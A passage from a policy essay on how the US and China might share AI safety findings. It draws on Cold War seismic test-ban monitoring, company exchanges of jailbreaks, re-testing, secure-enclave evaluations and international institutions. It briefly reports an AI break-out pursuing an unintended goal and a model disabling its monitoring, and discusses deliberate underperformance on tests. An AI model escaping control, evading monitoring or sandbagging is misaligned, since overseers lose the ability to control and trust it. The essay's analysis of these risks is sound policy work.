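The framework sorts cooperation by subject and covers less fully where information goes after the first recipient. Under the Chinese rule, for example, a report about an ordinary flaw may start with a civilian ministry and end up with an intelligence agency, and the engineer who sent it can't prevent this. Bucknall and colleagues mention existing checks on research partners, such as looking for military links, but those checks offer little protection if the law makes an honest partner pass information on. This objection is hard to answer for the details of an attack, but it matters much less for a defence that the sender would be happy for a rival's army to use.

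The paper also leaves the benefits of each area for later research. Shared protocols look safe largely because they contain what both sides already know, so a critic could say they are of little use. Two governments might agree on an excellent definition of an AI incident and never report an incident. Still, the US-China incident channel needs a shared definition and lacks one.

Opponents of cooperation can also cite the history in the paper, which acknowledges that American joint ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. The first head of Microsoft's Chinese laboratory went on to found a leading Chinese AI company. Few of the people involved would have described their work as helping a strategic rival. But residual networks improved AI well beyond China. It is hard to say which country gained more, and a government that worries about relative gains may refuse to cooperate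 even when the answer is uncertain.

A different critic might argue that the framework makes refusing to share look safer than it is, because it covers only the risks of cooperation. American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, so if each bloc uses AI to find flaws and keeps them secret, both stay exposed to each other and to criminals who find the same flaws. Sharing permissive action links was a good decision because someone in Washington also considered the risks of not sharing.

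### What AI companies share now

The leading American AI companies already have an arrangement for exchanging dangerous findings with one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

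- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

The forum keeps the scope narrow so that each item goes to a team that can use it. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents. For example, a company may train its model on made-up examples to close a known safety gap. The drafters of the 1986 nuclear convention removed a similar limit on how governments could use accident reports.

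The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, says that members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Outsiders will find this progress hard to judge because the exchange is confidential and the public has no examples to check. The forum also plans to share some tools that it considers too sensitive to publish, and to try exchanging information with AI companies outside its membership.

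The members compete fiercely, so the agreement shows that commercial rivals can share some dangerous information. But they have advantages that an American and a Chinese company would lack. All six are American or belong to American companies, and they can draw up contracts that the same courts will enforce. They still needed special legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

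The forum warns that companies will hold back if joining an exchange obliges them to report to a regulator. Microsoft faced a more extreme case of the same problem in 2025, when it held back because its partners might have to report to a foreign government that has its own hackers.

Companies can also publish part of a finding. Moonshot did this when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

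Every other developer could learn from these figures that the ability existed, roughly how strong it was and how well one defence had worked. An American lab could see that filtering the training data helps but is far from enough by itself. Attackers could also learn that training the model on the removed material might make it better at hacking. That became more practical on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power could then train it further.

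### Sharing between American and Chinese labs

The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story from 5 September, reports that shortly before the September 2026 talks, the United States suggested asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information directly to prevent cyberattacks that involve AI. Washington also wanted the two governments to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed attacks, according to the story, which relied on one anonymous source for its account of the proposal. The governments' public statements three weeks later mentioned the dialogue and the incident channel but not exchanges between companies.

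The same source said Washington was worried about a future Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. American labs would presumably be reluctant to share anything that might speed the development of such a model, including the methods they use to draw out hacking abilities in tests.

The labs could more easily share signs of an attack in progress, such as the network addresses a criminal group is using, copies of its malicious files, or the way its AI agents behave inside a network. This is the part of a cyber finding most like a weather reading, because it is immediately useful, goes out of date quickly as attackers change their methods, and reveals little about how to build a better model.

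Sharing warnings about attacks reveals which attacks the defenders have noticed. Cary and Del Rosso raise this problem with any large shared database of intrusions, because foreign spies who got into it could see which of their operations had been discovered. If a Chinese intelligence agency were behind an attack, an American warning to a Chinese lab might prompt the agency to change its methods. Chinese labs would have the same worry about American spies. The exchange would probably work best against ordinary criminals, whom neither government wants to protect.

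The dispute over copying models would also make sharing harder. In June the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model to help make Kimi K3. Anthropic might use similar methods to detect hackers and to detect companies copying its model, such as looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. If so, explaining to Moonshot how it caught the hackers could also show Moonshot how to avoid detection.

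Both countries have laws that would restrict the exchange. If Moonshot's model found a flaw in Microsoft's software, China's 2021 rule would let Moonshot tell Microsoft, but Moonshot could not tell OpenAI or Anthropic until the flaw was public. American export rules on hacking technology can require a licence for disclosing a flaw. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* points out that the Chinese subsidiary of an American company might need such a licence to make a report that Chinese law requires within two days. The US government rejected Microsoft's request to drop or change the licence requirement.

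Labs may not need to tell each other much about flaws in ordinary software, because only the software's maker can fix a flaw for everybody. Chinese law still allows a Chinese lab to warn a foreign maker. Both governments could promise not to punish a lab for warning the maker before it tells the government.

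## How a rival's reports can be checked

Rivals usually exchange data because they want to use it, but with nuclear testing they also did so to check on one another. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth much as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record them. A secret test may therefore leave evidence in other countries.

In July 1958 experts met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that only seismic waves could reveal a test deep enough to trap its radioactive debris. The British delegation proposed up to 170 monitoring posts on land. These would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT), and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviets estimated that this would take 20 inspections a year, and the Americans estimated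 100. Nobody built the posts. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), by an Italian seismologist who took part in later talks, tells this history.

### Trial exchanges of seismic data

Experts held further meetings in Geneva until 1973, without concrete results. Two Swedish researchers concluded that seismologists needed a standing group with a clear mandate. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

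The group planned two levels of exchange. For every signal, a station would report a few numbers, such as when the signal arrived and how strong it was. It would send the full recording only if another country asked. AI testers could similarly share short reports by default and full test records on request.

The short reports were small enough to send by telex over the WMO's weather network. A trial in 1984 was the first to use that network regularly, according to the Conference on Disarmament. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, each analysed the data, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. More than 50 countries took part in the last trial, which ran from 1995 to 2000 and used a single prototype centre in Arlington.

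Most of the seismic data came from natural earthquakes, so countries could practise exchanging it for years without revealing anything about their weapons. By 1996, when governments had a test-ban treaty to verify, seismologists had been exchanging data for well over a decade.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Small explosions are easier to detect from nearby. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

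The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July American scientists had installed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The arrangement, made by a private group rather than the two governments, was reciprocal. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that a Soviet team would set up equipment in Nevada later that year.

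In September 1987 the scientists set off three chemical explosions of known size in Kazakhstan to see what their instruments would record. Two 9-ton charges each produced a magnitude of about 3.1. The 20-ton charge produced only 2.7, because part of the blast broke through to the surface. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) lists these results. Without such tests, a seismologist could easily misjudge the size of an explosion from its signal.

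### From magnitude to yield

For nuclear tests in hard rock near Semipalatinsk, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards give the formula

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. For a 1-kiloton test the logarithm is 0, so the magnitude is 4.45. For 10 kilotons the logarithm is 1 and the magnitude is 5.20. For the American test site in Nevada, the formula is

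m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y.

| Yield | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.73 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 |

The old, stable rock of Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the geologically active western United States. This mattered because a 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons. A Soviet test there at exactly that limit would have had a magnitude of 6.08. An American who used the formula for Nevada tests would have put its yield at about 470 kilotons and accused Moscow of cheating.

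Van der Vink and Paine argue that in the 1980s, American opponents of a test ban misrepresented the measurement uncertainties in seismic monitoring, then presented them as a fatal flaw.

Geology also made an honest report hard to believe. In 1960 the Soviet delegation said that a 660-ton chemical explosion had produced a seismic signal as strong as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada would produce. The American physicist Albert Latter would not accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues find the claim understandable now that seismologists know how much the geology of the two sites differs.

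### How other stations expose a false record

To locate an explosion, seismologists have to work out its latitude, longitude, depth and time. Each station contributes one arrival time, so four stations are generally enough to find these four unknowns, and any others serve as a check.

Suppose ten stations record a test, and the country responsible alters the record from its own station so that the waves seem to arrive five seconds late. Because the waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second, the false record would put the explosion about 40 kilometres further from that station than the other nine records do. Halving the height of the recorded waves would lower that station's magnitude by 0.3, though ordinary variation between stations might hide this change. Deleting the signal would not hide the test if foreign stations had recorded it, because the country does not control their data.

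### The test-ban monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. CTBTO (2025), the body in Vienna that is building the treaty's monitoring system, plans 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations include 170 seismic ones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The others detect sound waves in the oceans and the air or collect radioactive particles and gases. By July 2026 more than 90 per cent of the facilities were running.

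Countries usually operate the stations on their own territory. The stations send their data over a secure network to a data centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to every country that has signed the treaty. Within hours of a suspected explosion, these countries receive its location, time, depth and magnitude. A small country gets the same data as the United States or China and can ask its own seismologists to check the centre's conclusions.

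The treaty itself is not in force. CTBTO (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but nine countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. Those three have signed it, so they can still receive the data. Until the treaty enters into force, no country can use it to demand an inspection of a suspicious site.

Each station in the nuclear treaty monitoring system must be online at least 98 per cent of the time, which allows about a week of downtime a year, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. The article is about a new American station in Antarctica that detects low-frequency sound. The station was certified in October 2026, about a year after Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing, so technical cooperation continued even as the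 policy against testing came under strain.

### A signal too small to explain

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Another official put its magnitude at about 2.75. China called the accusation groundless.

Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, said the network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The system can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not show their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that might have come from an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. Liang (2026) reports these findings in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according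 to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

The Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of only about 5 tons for a magnitude of 2.75. This figure is very rough, since the formula is based on much larger explosions at a different site. DiNanno also alleged that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang cites an American study that found this might reduce the apparent yield in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. If China did muffle the test, the true yield could have been 100 to 200 tons. It could also have been zero, if the signal came from an earthquake.

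The system makes cheating with large tests very hard to hide, but when a test is very small, the data may be consistent with both a government's accusation and its rival's denial.

### The Russian stations that fell silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Four international monitoring stations detected an event at the same time, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). Russia could not hide the explosion, but outsiders needed samples of the air downwind to learn what radioactive material it had released.

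The two Russian stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. A simulation showed the plume reaching them on 10 and 11 August. Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues", The Fiji Times reported. Two more stations then stopped, though news reports disagree about which ones. By 20 August Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again, according to RFE/RL. Russia also said it had no obligation to share the data, the South China Morning Post reported.

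DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* quotes Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna, who thought the Russian stations might have been shut down deliberately because they lay in the path of the air from the accident. The simulated plume stayed almost entirely over Russia, so foreign stations could not replace the missing samples.

A rough calculation supports his suspicion. Russia had seven such stations, by DW's count. If each was offline 2 per cent of the time and they failed independently, the chance that at least four would be offline at any given moment was about 1 in 190,000. But a fault in a shared communications link could cut off several at once, and Russia blamed the network. Separate breakdowns are therefore very unlikely, but the calculation doesn't show whether the cause was a common fault or an order to switch the stations off.

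### Re-testing an AI model

Checks on arms-control treaties rely on physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent way to detect harm in advance. The closest substitute is to rerun a rival's test, which is easiest with open-weight models.

Suppose Chinese testers report that a model succeeds at 20 per cent of hacking tasks of a certain kind. American testers try it on 100 independent tasks of the same kind. If the claim is true, the standard error of their result, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

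√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

About 95 per cent of such re-tests would score within two standard errors of the true rate, or between 12 and 28 per cent. Only a gap of roughly 8 points or more would be good evidence against the claim. If the original figure also came from 100 tasks, it has its own error, and the gap would have to be about 11 points.

Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty slowly, and the testers would need 1,600 tasks to cut the 8 points to 2. The tasks must also be independent, because ten variations on each of ten problems may provide little more information than ten tasks would. The standard error could then approach 13 points.

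A re-test could miss even a large false claim. If a government reports that its model succeeds 20 per cent of the time when the true rate is 28 per cent, the re-test has only about an even chance of scoring the 28 or more needed to expose the understatement.

These figures also assume that both sides use the same method, but a developer that wants a low score can use poor prompts, allow few attempts or withhold useful tools. Anyone who copies its method will get the same low score and appear to confirm the result. A more skilful tester may get a higher score, but cannot tell whether the developer was dishonest or just bad at testing.

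No one can re-test a model they don't know exists. Re-testing would not uncover a suppressed incident either. The July break-out depended on a particular group of agents in a particular training environment, so running the same model elsewhere might produce nothing unusual.

### False reports and missing reports

A *false report* misdescribes something the other side already knows about, such as a named model's score. With a *missing report*, the other side may not know there is anything to ask about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They say states would have to verify the declared uses of AI chips and separately check that there were no undeclared uses.

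The table shows which problem each proposed tool could help with.

| Tool | False reports | Missing reports | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-testing | Exposes large errors | No help | In use for open-weight models |
| Cryptographic commitment | Prevents later changes to a result | No help | Established technology |
| Secure hardware | Shows that a particular model produced a particular score | No help if the developer never submits the model | Pilot tests in 2026 |
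| Inspectors and interviews | Can compare reports with records and staff accounts | Some help | Interviews possible soon; inspections need an agreement |
| Whistleblowers | Can reveal altered results | Can reveal hidden models and incidents | Possible soon |
| National intelligence | Can contradict a report | Can find hidden sites or intercept messages | In use, but hard for others to check |

### Committing to a result

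A lab may want to prove that it recorded a dangerous finding in March without revealing the finding until June, when the affected companies have fixed the flaw. It could use a cryptographic commitment:

1. The lab puts the finding and a long random number in a file.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing the file would change the string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the file.
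3. In March the lab sends its rival only the string.
4. In June it sends the file. The rival runs the same function and checks that the strings match.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file held only a whole-number percentage, the rival could run all 101 possibilities through the function and see which one matched.

A commitment proves that the file has not changed, but a lab could have put false results in it. The lab could also commit to several results and later reveal the most convenient one. A public log of commitments would make that easier to spot. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a log, with signed entries that tie each score to a particular model and test.

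### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Those signatures would come from secure hardware, which could also keep the tester's questions and the developer's model secret during a test. Each side puts its secrets into an *enclave*, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test of this kind on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's closed models. In outline, the method works like this:

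1. One side starts an enclave on a rented computer. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key that depends on numbers the manufacturer built into it.
2. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the tester sends in encrypted questions.
4. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they have agreed should get them. Then it shuts down.

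The questions, on subjects including weapons and cyberattacks, came from a private set that no model had seen. AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another test with its own private questions.

The method still required a good deal of trust in Google. Some of the company's code remained secret because replacing it with open code would have taken too much work. Google also ran the cloud service and helped verify the enclave's signature. AVERI knew about the secret code and accepted the arrangement.

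A Chinese ministry probably would not trust this protection, because it depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user. In this test the provider was Google and the chips came from Intel and Nvidia, all American companies that the US government might pressure. American testers would have the same objection to a Chinese cloud with Chinese chips.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several kinds of secure hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the score more believable, but a weakness in any one of the systems could expose the model and the questions. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but is far slower.

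Computing overhead has become less of an obstacle. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors, about a hundred times slower than on an AI chip. Trask and colleagues put the overhead on a suitable AI chip at under 5 per cent and found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. But their pilot used one chip, while the largest models need many working together, and nobody in it had to protect secrets from a hostile government.

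Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for a developer to train its model to fail them, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out. The developer could still train the model to do badly at hacking in general, or submit a weaker model. If the model is already on sale, users could check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log, but an unreleased model has no public version to compare.

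*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that agreements without technical verification are likely to fail. That warning is probably too strong for agreements to share safety reports. The nuclear accident convention has lasted forty years without inspectors, though it did not produce an explanation of the 2017 ruthenium cloud.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

People are more likely than hardware to reveal that a rival failed to report something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that whistleblower programmes and interviews by international inspectors could be ready in less than a year, while an AI system that examines a company's secret data and releases only a harmless conclusion would take one to four years.

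The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden accident has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If only five people know the secret, the chance that one of them reveals it is about 10 per cent. A company could lower that chance further by telling only its most loyal staff. An engineer who tells a rival government about an accident might also be prosecuted as a spy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore includes possible offers of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. An offer of asylum would protect the engineer, but the engineer's own government might see it as recruitment by a foreign intelligence service.

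Inspectors could examine records that outsiders never see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposed AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. But an inspector who can read a lab's incident records may also learn how its models work, so the lab would want to keep inspectors out of the places where they might find problems.

Governments can also check a rival's reports with their own intelligence services, without the rival's permission. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Each side would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring, a commitment borrowed from Cold War arms treaties.

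Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands and perhaps millions have no known owner.

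Most of these proposals aim to enforce limits on AI development, so they focus on finding chips and checking what they are used for. This could reveal a rival's undisclosed training site, but it would be much less likely to reveal that a model at a known site had disabled its monitoring for an afternoon.

A government also has to persuade outsiders that its intelligence is right. When American officials accused China of the 2020 test, they gave a time and a magnitude, and seismologists in Norway could check their own records. If American officials used an intercepted message to accuse a Chinese lab of hiding an accident, Norwegian experts would have no records of their own to check, and the United States might lose its source by publishing the message.

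Regular declarations could make some omissions easier to expose. Each developer could sign a monthly declaration listing its incidents above an agreed threshold, or stating that it had none. A late declaration would be as obvious as a monitoring station that stopped reporting. A company that hid an accident would have to sign a false declaration, which a whistleblower or leaked record could later contradict. Without such evidence, though, a false declaration would look the same as an honest one.

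## Institutions that could carry the exchange

An exchange needs an institution to receive each side's reports, decide who else may read them, and notice when one is missing. National weather services and the WMO do this for weather. AI has several candidates, but some are only ideas, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that any was passing confidential safety information between the two blocs.

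| Design | Members | Legal force | What it could carry | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Two governments | No duty to report | Urgent warnings | Announced in September |
| WMO-like technical agency | Potentially every state | Treaty and technical rules | Incident reports, test methods, pooled statistics | Does not exist |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | Public assessments | At work |
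| UN global dialogue | All 193 UN members | None | Statements, perhaps a common form | Next session in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members | Treaty that needs three ratifications | Standards and good practice | China ratified first, in November |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert authors | None | Published research | In use as a reference |
| Clearing house in a third state | Companies and governments that sign up | Contracts | Confidential reports without names | Hypothetical |
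| Unofficial dialogues | Scientists, scholars, former officials | None | Draft definitions, exercises | Running |

### The bilateral channel alone

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommend a channel between only the U.S. and Chinese governments. Their reason is that the two countries lead in AI and every extra member would bring its own agenda. They want a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts that avoids arguments about blame. The existing telephone line between the two defence ministries would be too slow because each call needs 48 hours' notice.

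One proposal would have the State Department run the American side with help from CAISI, the government's testing centre. The department already hosts the office that exchanges nuclear notices with Moscow. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. The actual talks, however, have gone through the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier.

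Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing AI dialogue modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. Subgroups would include people from industry, whom the official plan has so far left out.

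Both versions depend on relations between Washington and Beijing. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks with the United States on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, as a former American diplomat recalls in ChinaTalk. Elmgren and Koh also acknowledge that some in Washington worry Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. They think this is less likely if both governments feel equally vulnerable, and they point out that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

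### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, and the UN cannot review or change their findings. They write annual reports and shorter briefs on particular subjects, all about non-military AI.

The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined the July break-out at OpenAI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions that researchers had long warned about were all present: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief took two months to appear, which is quick for an accident investigation but far too slow for a warning.

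The panel also defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If the US-China channel used this definition, neither government would have to accept the other's wording, though they would still have to decide what "reliably" means.

The panel would be a poor recipient for secrets because its job is to inform everybody. It could also lose standing if it had to rule on whether a country had hidden an accident. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies in their first annual report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, warns that such bodies decline when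 they lose either scientific credibility or political acceptance.

All 193 UN members took part in the first global dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The United States had objected to the project at the Security Council the previous September, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, but it still sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The dialogue's mandate ends after the next session, in New York in May 2027, unless governments renew it.

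Countries that meet once a year could approve a common form for incident reports, but they would meet too rarely to pass the reports on. Some would also want to address other things first. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank building up poorer countries' abilities first, while most other groups put safety first.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also leads the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of research on advanced AI. The report does not bind governments, and because it draws on published work, it cannot carry confidential findings either. But it gives both sides a vocabulary that neither invented. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, suggests organising the US-China talks around the report's three groups of risks: misuse by people outside government, malfunctions,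 and wider effects on society. The centre considers misuse the most promising place to start.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only new body in the table with a founding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended its launch in July and called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing Daily reported that China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November.

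The treaty restricts WAICO to civilian AI. Magliveras (2026) lists its functions, which include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, coordinating technical standards, sharing good practice and supporting open-source development. One of WAICO's purposes is to address AI risks together, but none of the listed functions is to collect incident reports. The Council, in which every member has a seat, could create a subsidiary body to collect them.

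The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 make a quorum and 18 of those 26 can pass a decision. China could therefore be outvoted under these rules, although it proposed the organisation, hosts it and has most of the AI expertise among its members.

Collecting safety reports does not seem to be a priority for WAICO. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, Yicai reported. Any state can join, but the United States treats serious participation as incompatible with its own partnership, Pax Silica.

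The organisation's membership would also trouble American companies. Iran signed on 31 July, along with Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). (A map published in late August still placed Vietnam outside both blocs.) American sanctions would make it very hard for OpenAI to send the organisation technical reports if it shared them with Iran.

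WAICO might work better as a collecting point for one bloc. In the weather system, a reading from Poland went to a regional hub before it reached Washington. A Brazilian or Kazakh report could go to Shanghai and a Japanese one to the network of AI safety institutes, and the two hubs would then exchange an agreed selection. Each bloc would decide which of its reports to share, which would make the arrangement easier to accept but less useful for discovering what the other side had left out.

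### A technical agency or a neutral clearing house

An AI body modeled on the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) would have a treaty, permanent technical commissions and an official contact in each country. It could require members to share a minimum set of reports and recommend that they share a second set. In return, members would get pooled statistics, test methods and training.

This would take years, and few members would have much to contribute. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. About 190 countries share the rest. Trump's rejection of global control over AI also makes American membership unlikely while he is in office.

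Some of the technical work could begin in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, which already works on ways to test AI. At the union's July 2026 summit, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation resources. An American laboratory could use shared test software without joining a new treaty, but using it would not oblige the laboratory to reveal any results.

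A smaller option would be a clearing house, an office that receives reports from companies and governments in both blocs, removes the senders' names and passes on what each member is allowed to see. It could be based in Singapore, which has ties to both blocs and has run multinational AI tests.

The office could hold the two blocs' quarterly reports in escrow and release them only when both had arrived, so neither side would have to go first. Staff could also check whether either report was nearly empty before releasing the other, but they could not tell whether that bloc had little to report or was withholding information.

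Removing names from accident reports protects companies less than it might seem, because so few build the most advanced models. If eight companies could have had a certain accident, a reader has a one-in-eight chance of guessing which one did. A useful report needs details such as the method involved, and if only two of the eight use that method, the chance rises to one in two.

Singapore would also have to withstand pressure from both blocs. A state that depends on American chips could find it hard to refuse an American request to see the files. Sweden was in a stronger position during the Cold War trials of seismic exchange because its centre was one of several that analysed the same data. Two or three clearing houses with identical copies would be harder to pressure than one, but they would give spies more targets.

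### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and scholars can meet when their governments are not talking. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI for years, and Brookings credits it with exploring new problems before either government had settled its position. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers from China and the West. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies and support research into independent verification.

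Such groups cannot issue official warnings, and their members usually lack access to companies' secrets or permission to reveal them. But they can draft a definition, run an emergency drill or find out which questions the other side refuses to discuss. They can sometimes do more, like the private American group that put seismic instruments in Kazakhstan.

That project needed Moscow's consent, and both governments would have to at least tolerate an AI equivalent. To test a closed model, the scientists would also need its owner to join them.

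### Companies own most of the information

A minister can order a public weather service to send its readings. AI companies would have to agree or be compelled, and several kinds of law discourage them from sharing.

- **Trade secrecy.** A trade secret keeps its legal protection only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. An American company can share one with another American company under a contract, but it would struggle to enforce that contract against a Chinese ministry.
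- **Export controls.** American rules can treat a technical explanation to a foreigner as an export that needs a licence. Published information is generally exempt, so a company might be free to tell the whole world something that it could not tell one Chinese laboratory in confidence. China's rule on software flaws puts similar limits on Chinese companies.
- **Competition law.** American law does not forbid companies to warn one another about danger. It does forbid agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging launch dates or details of unreleased models could look like part of such an agreement, and jointly delaying a launch would be riskier still.

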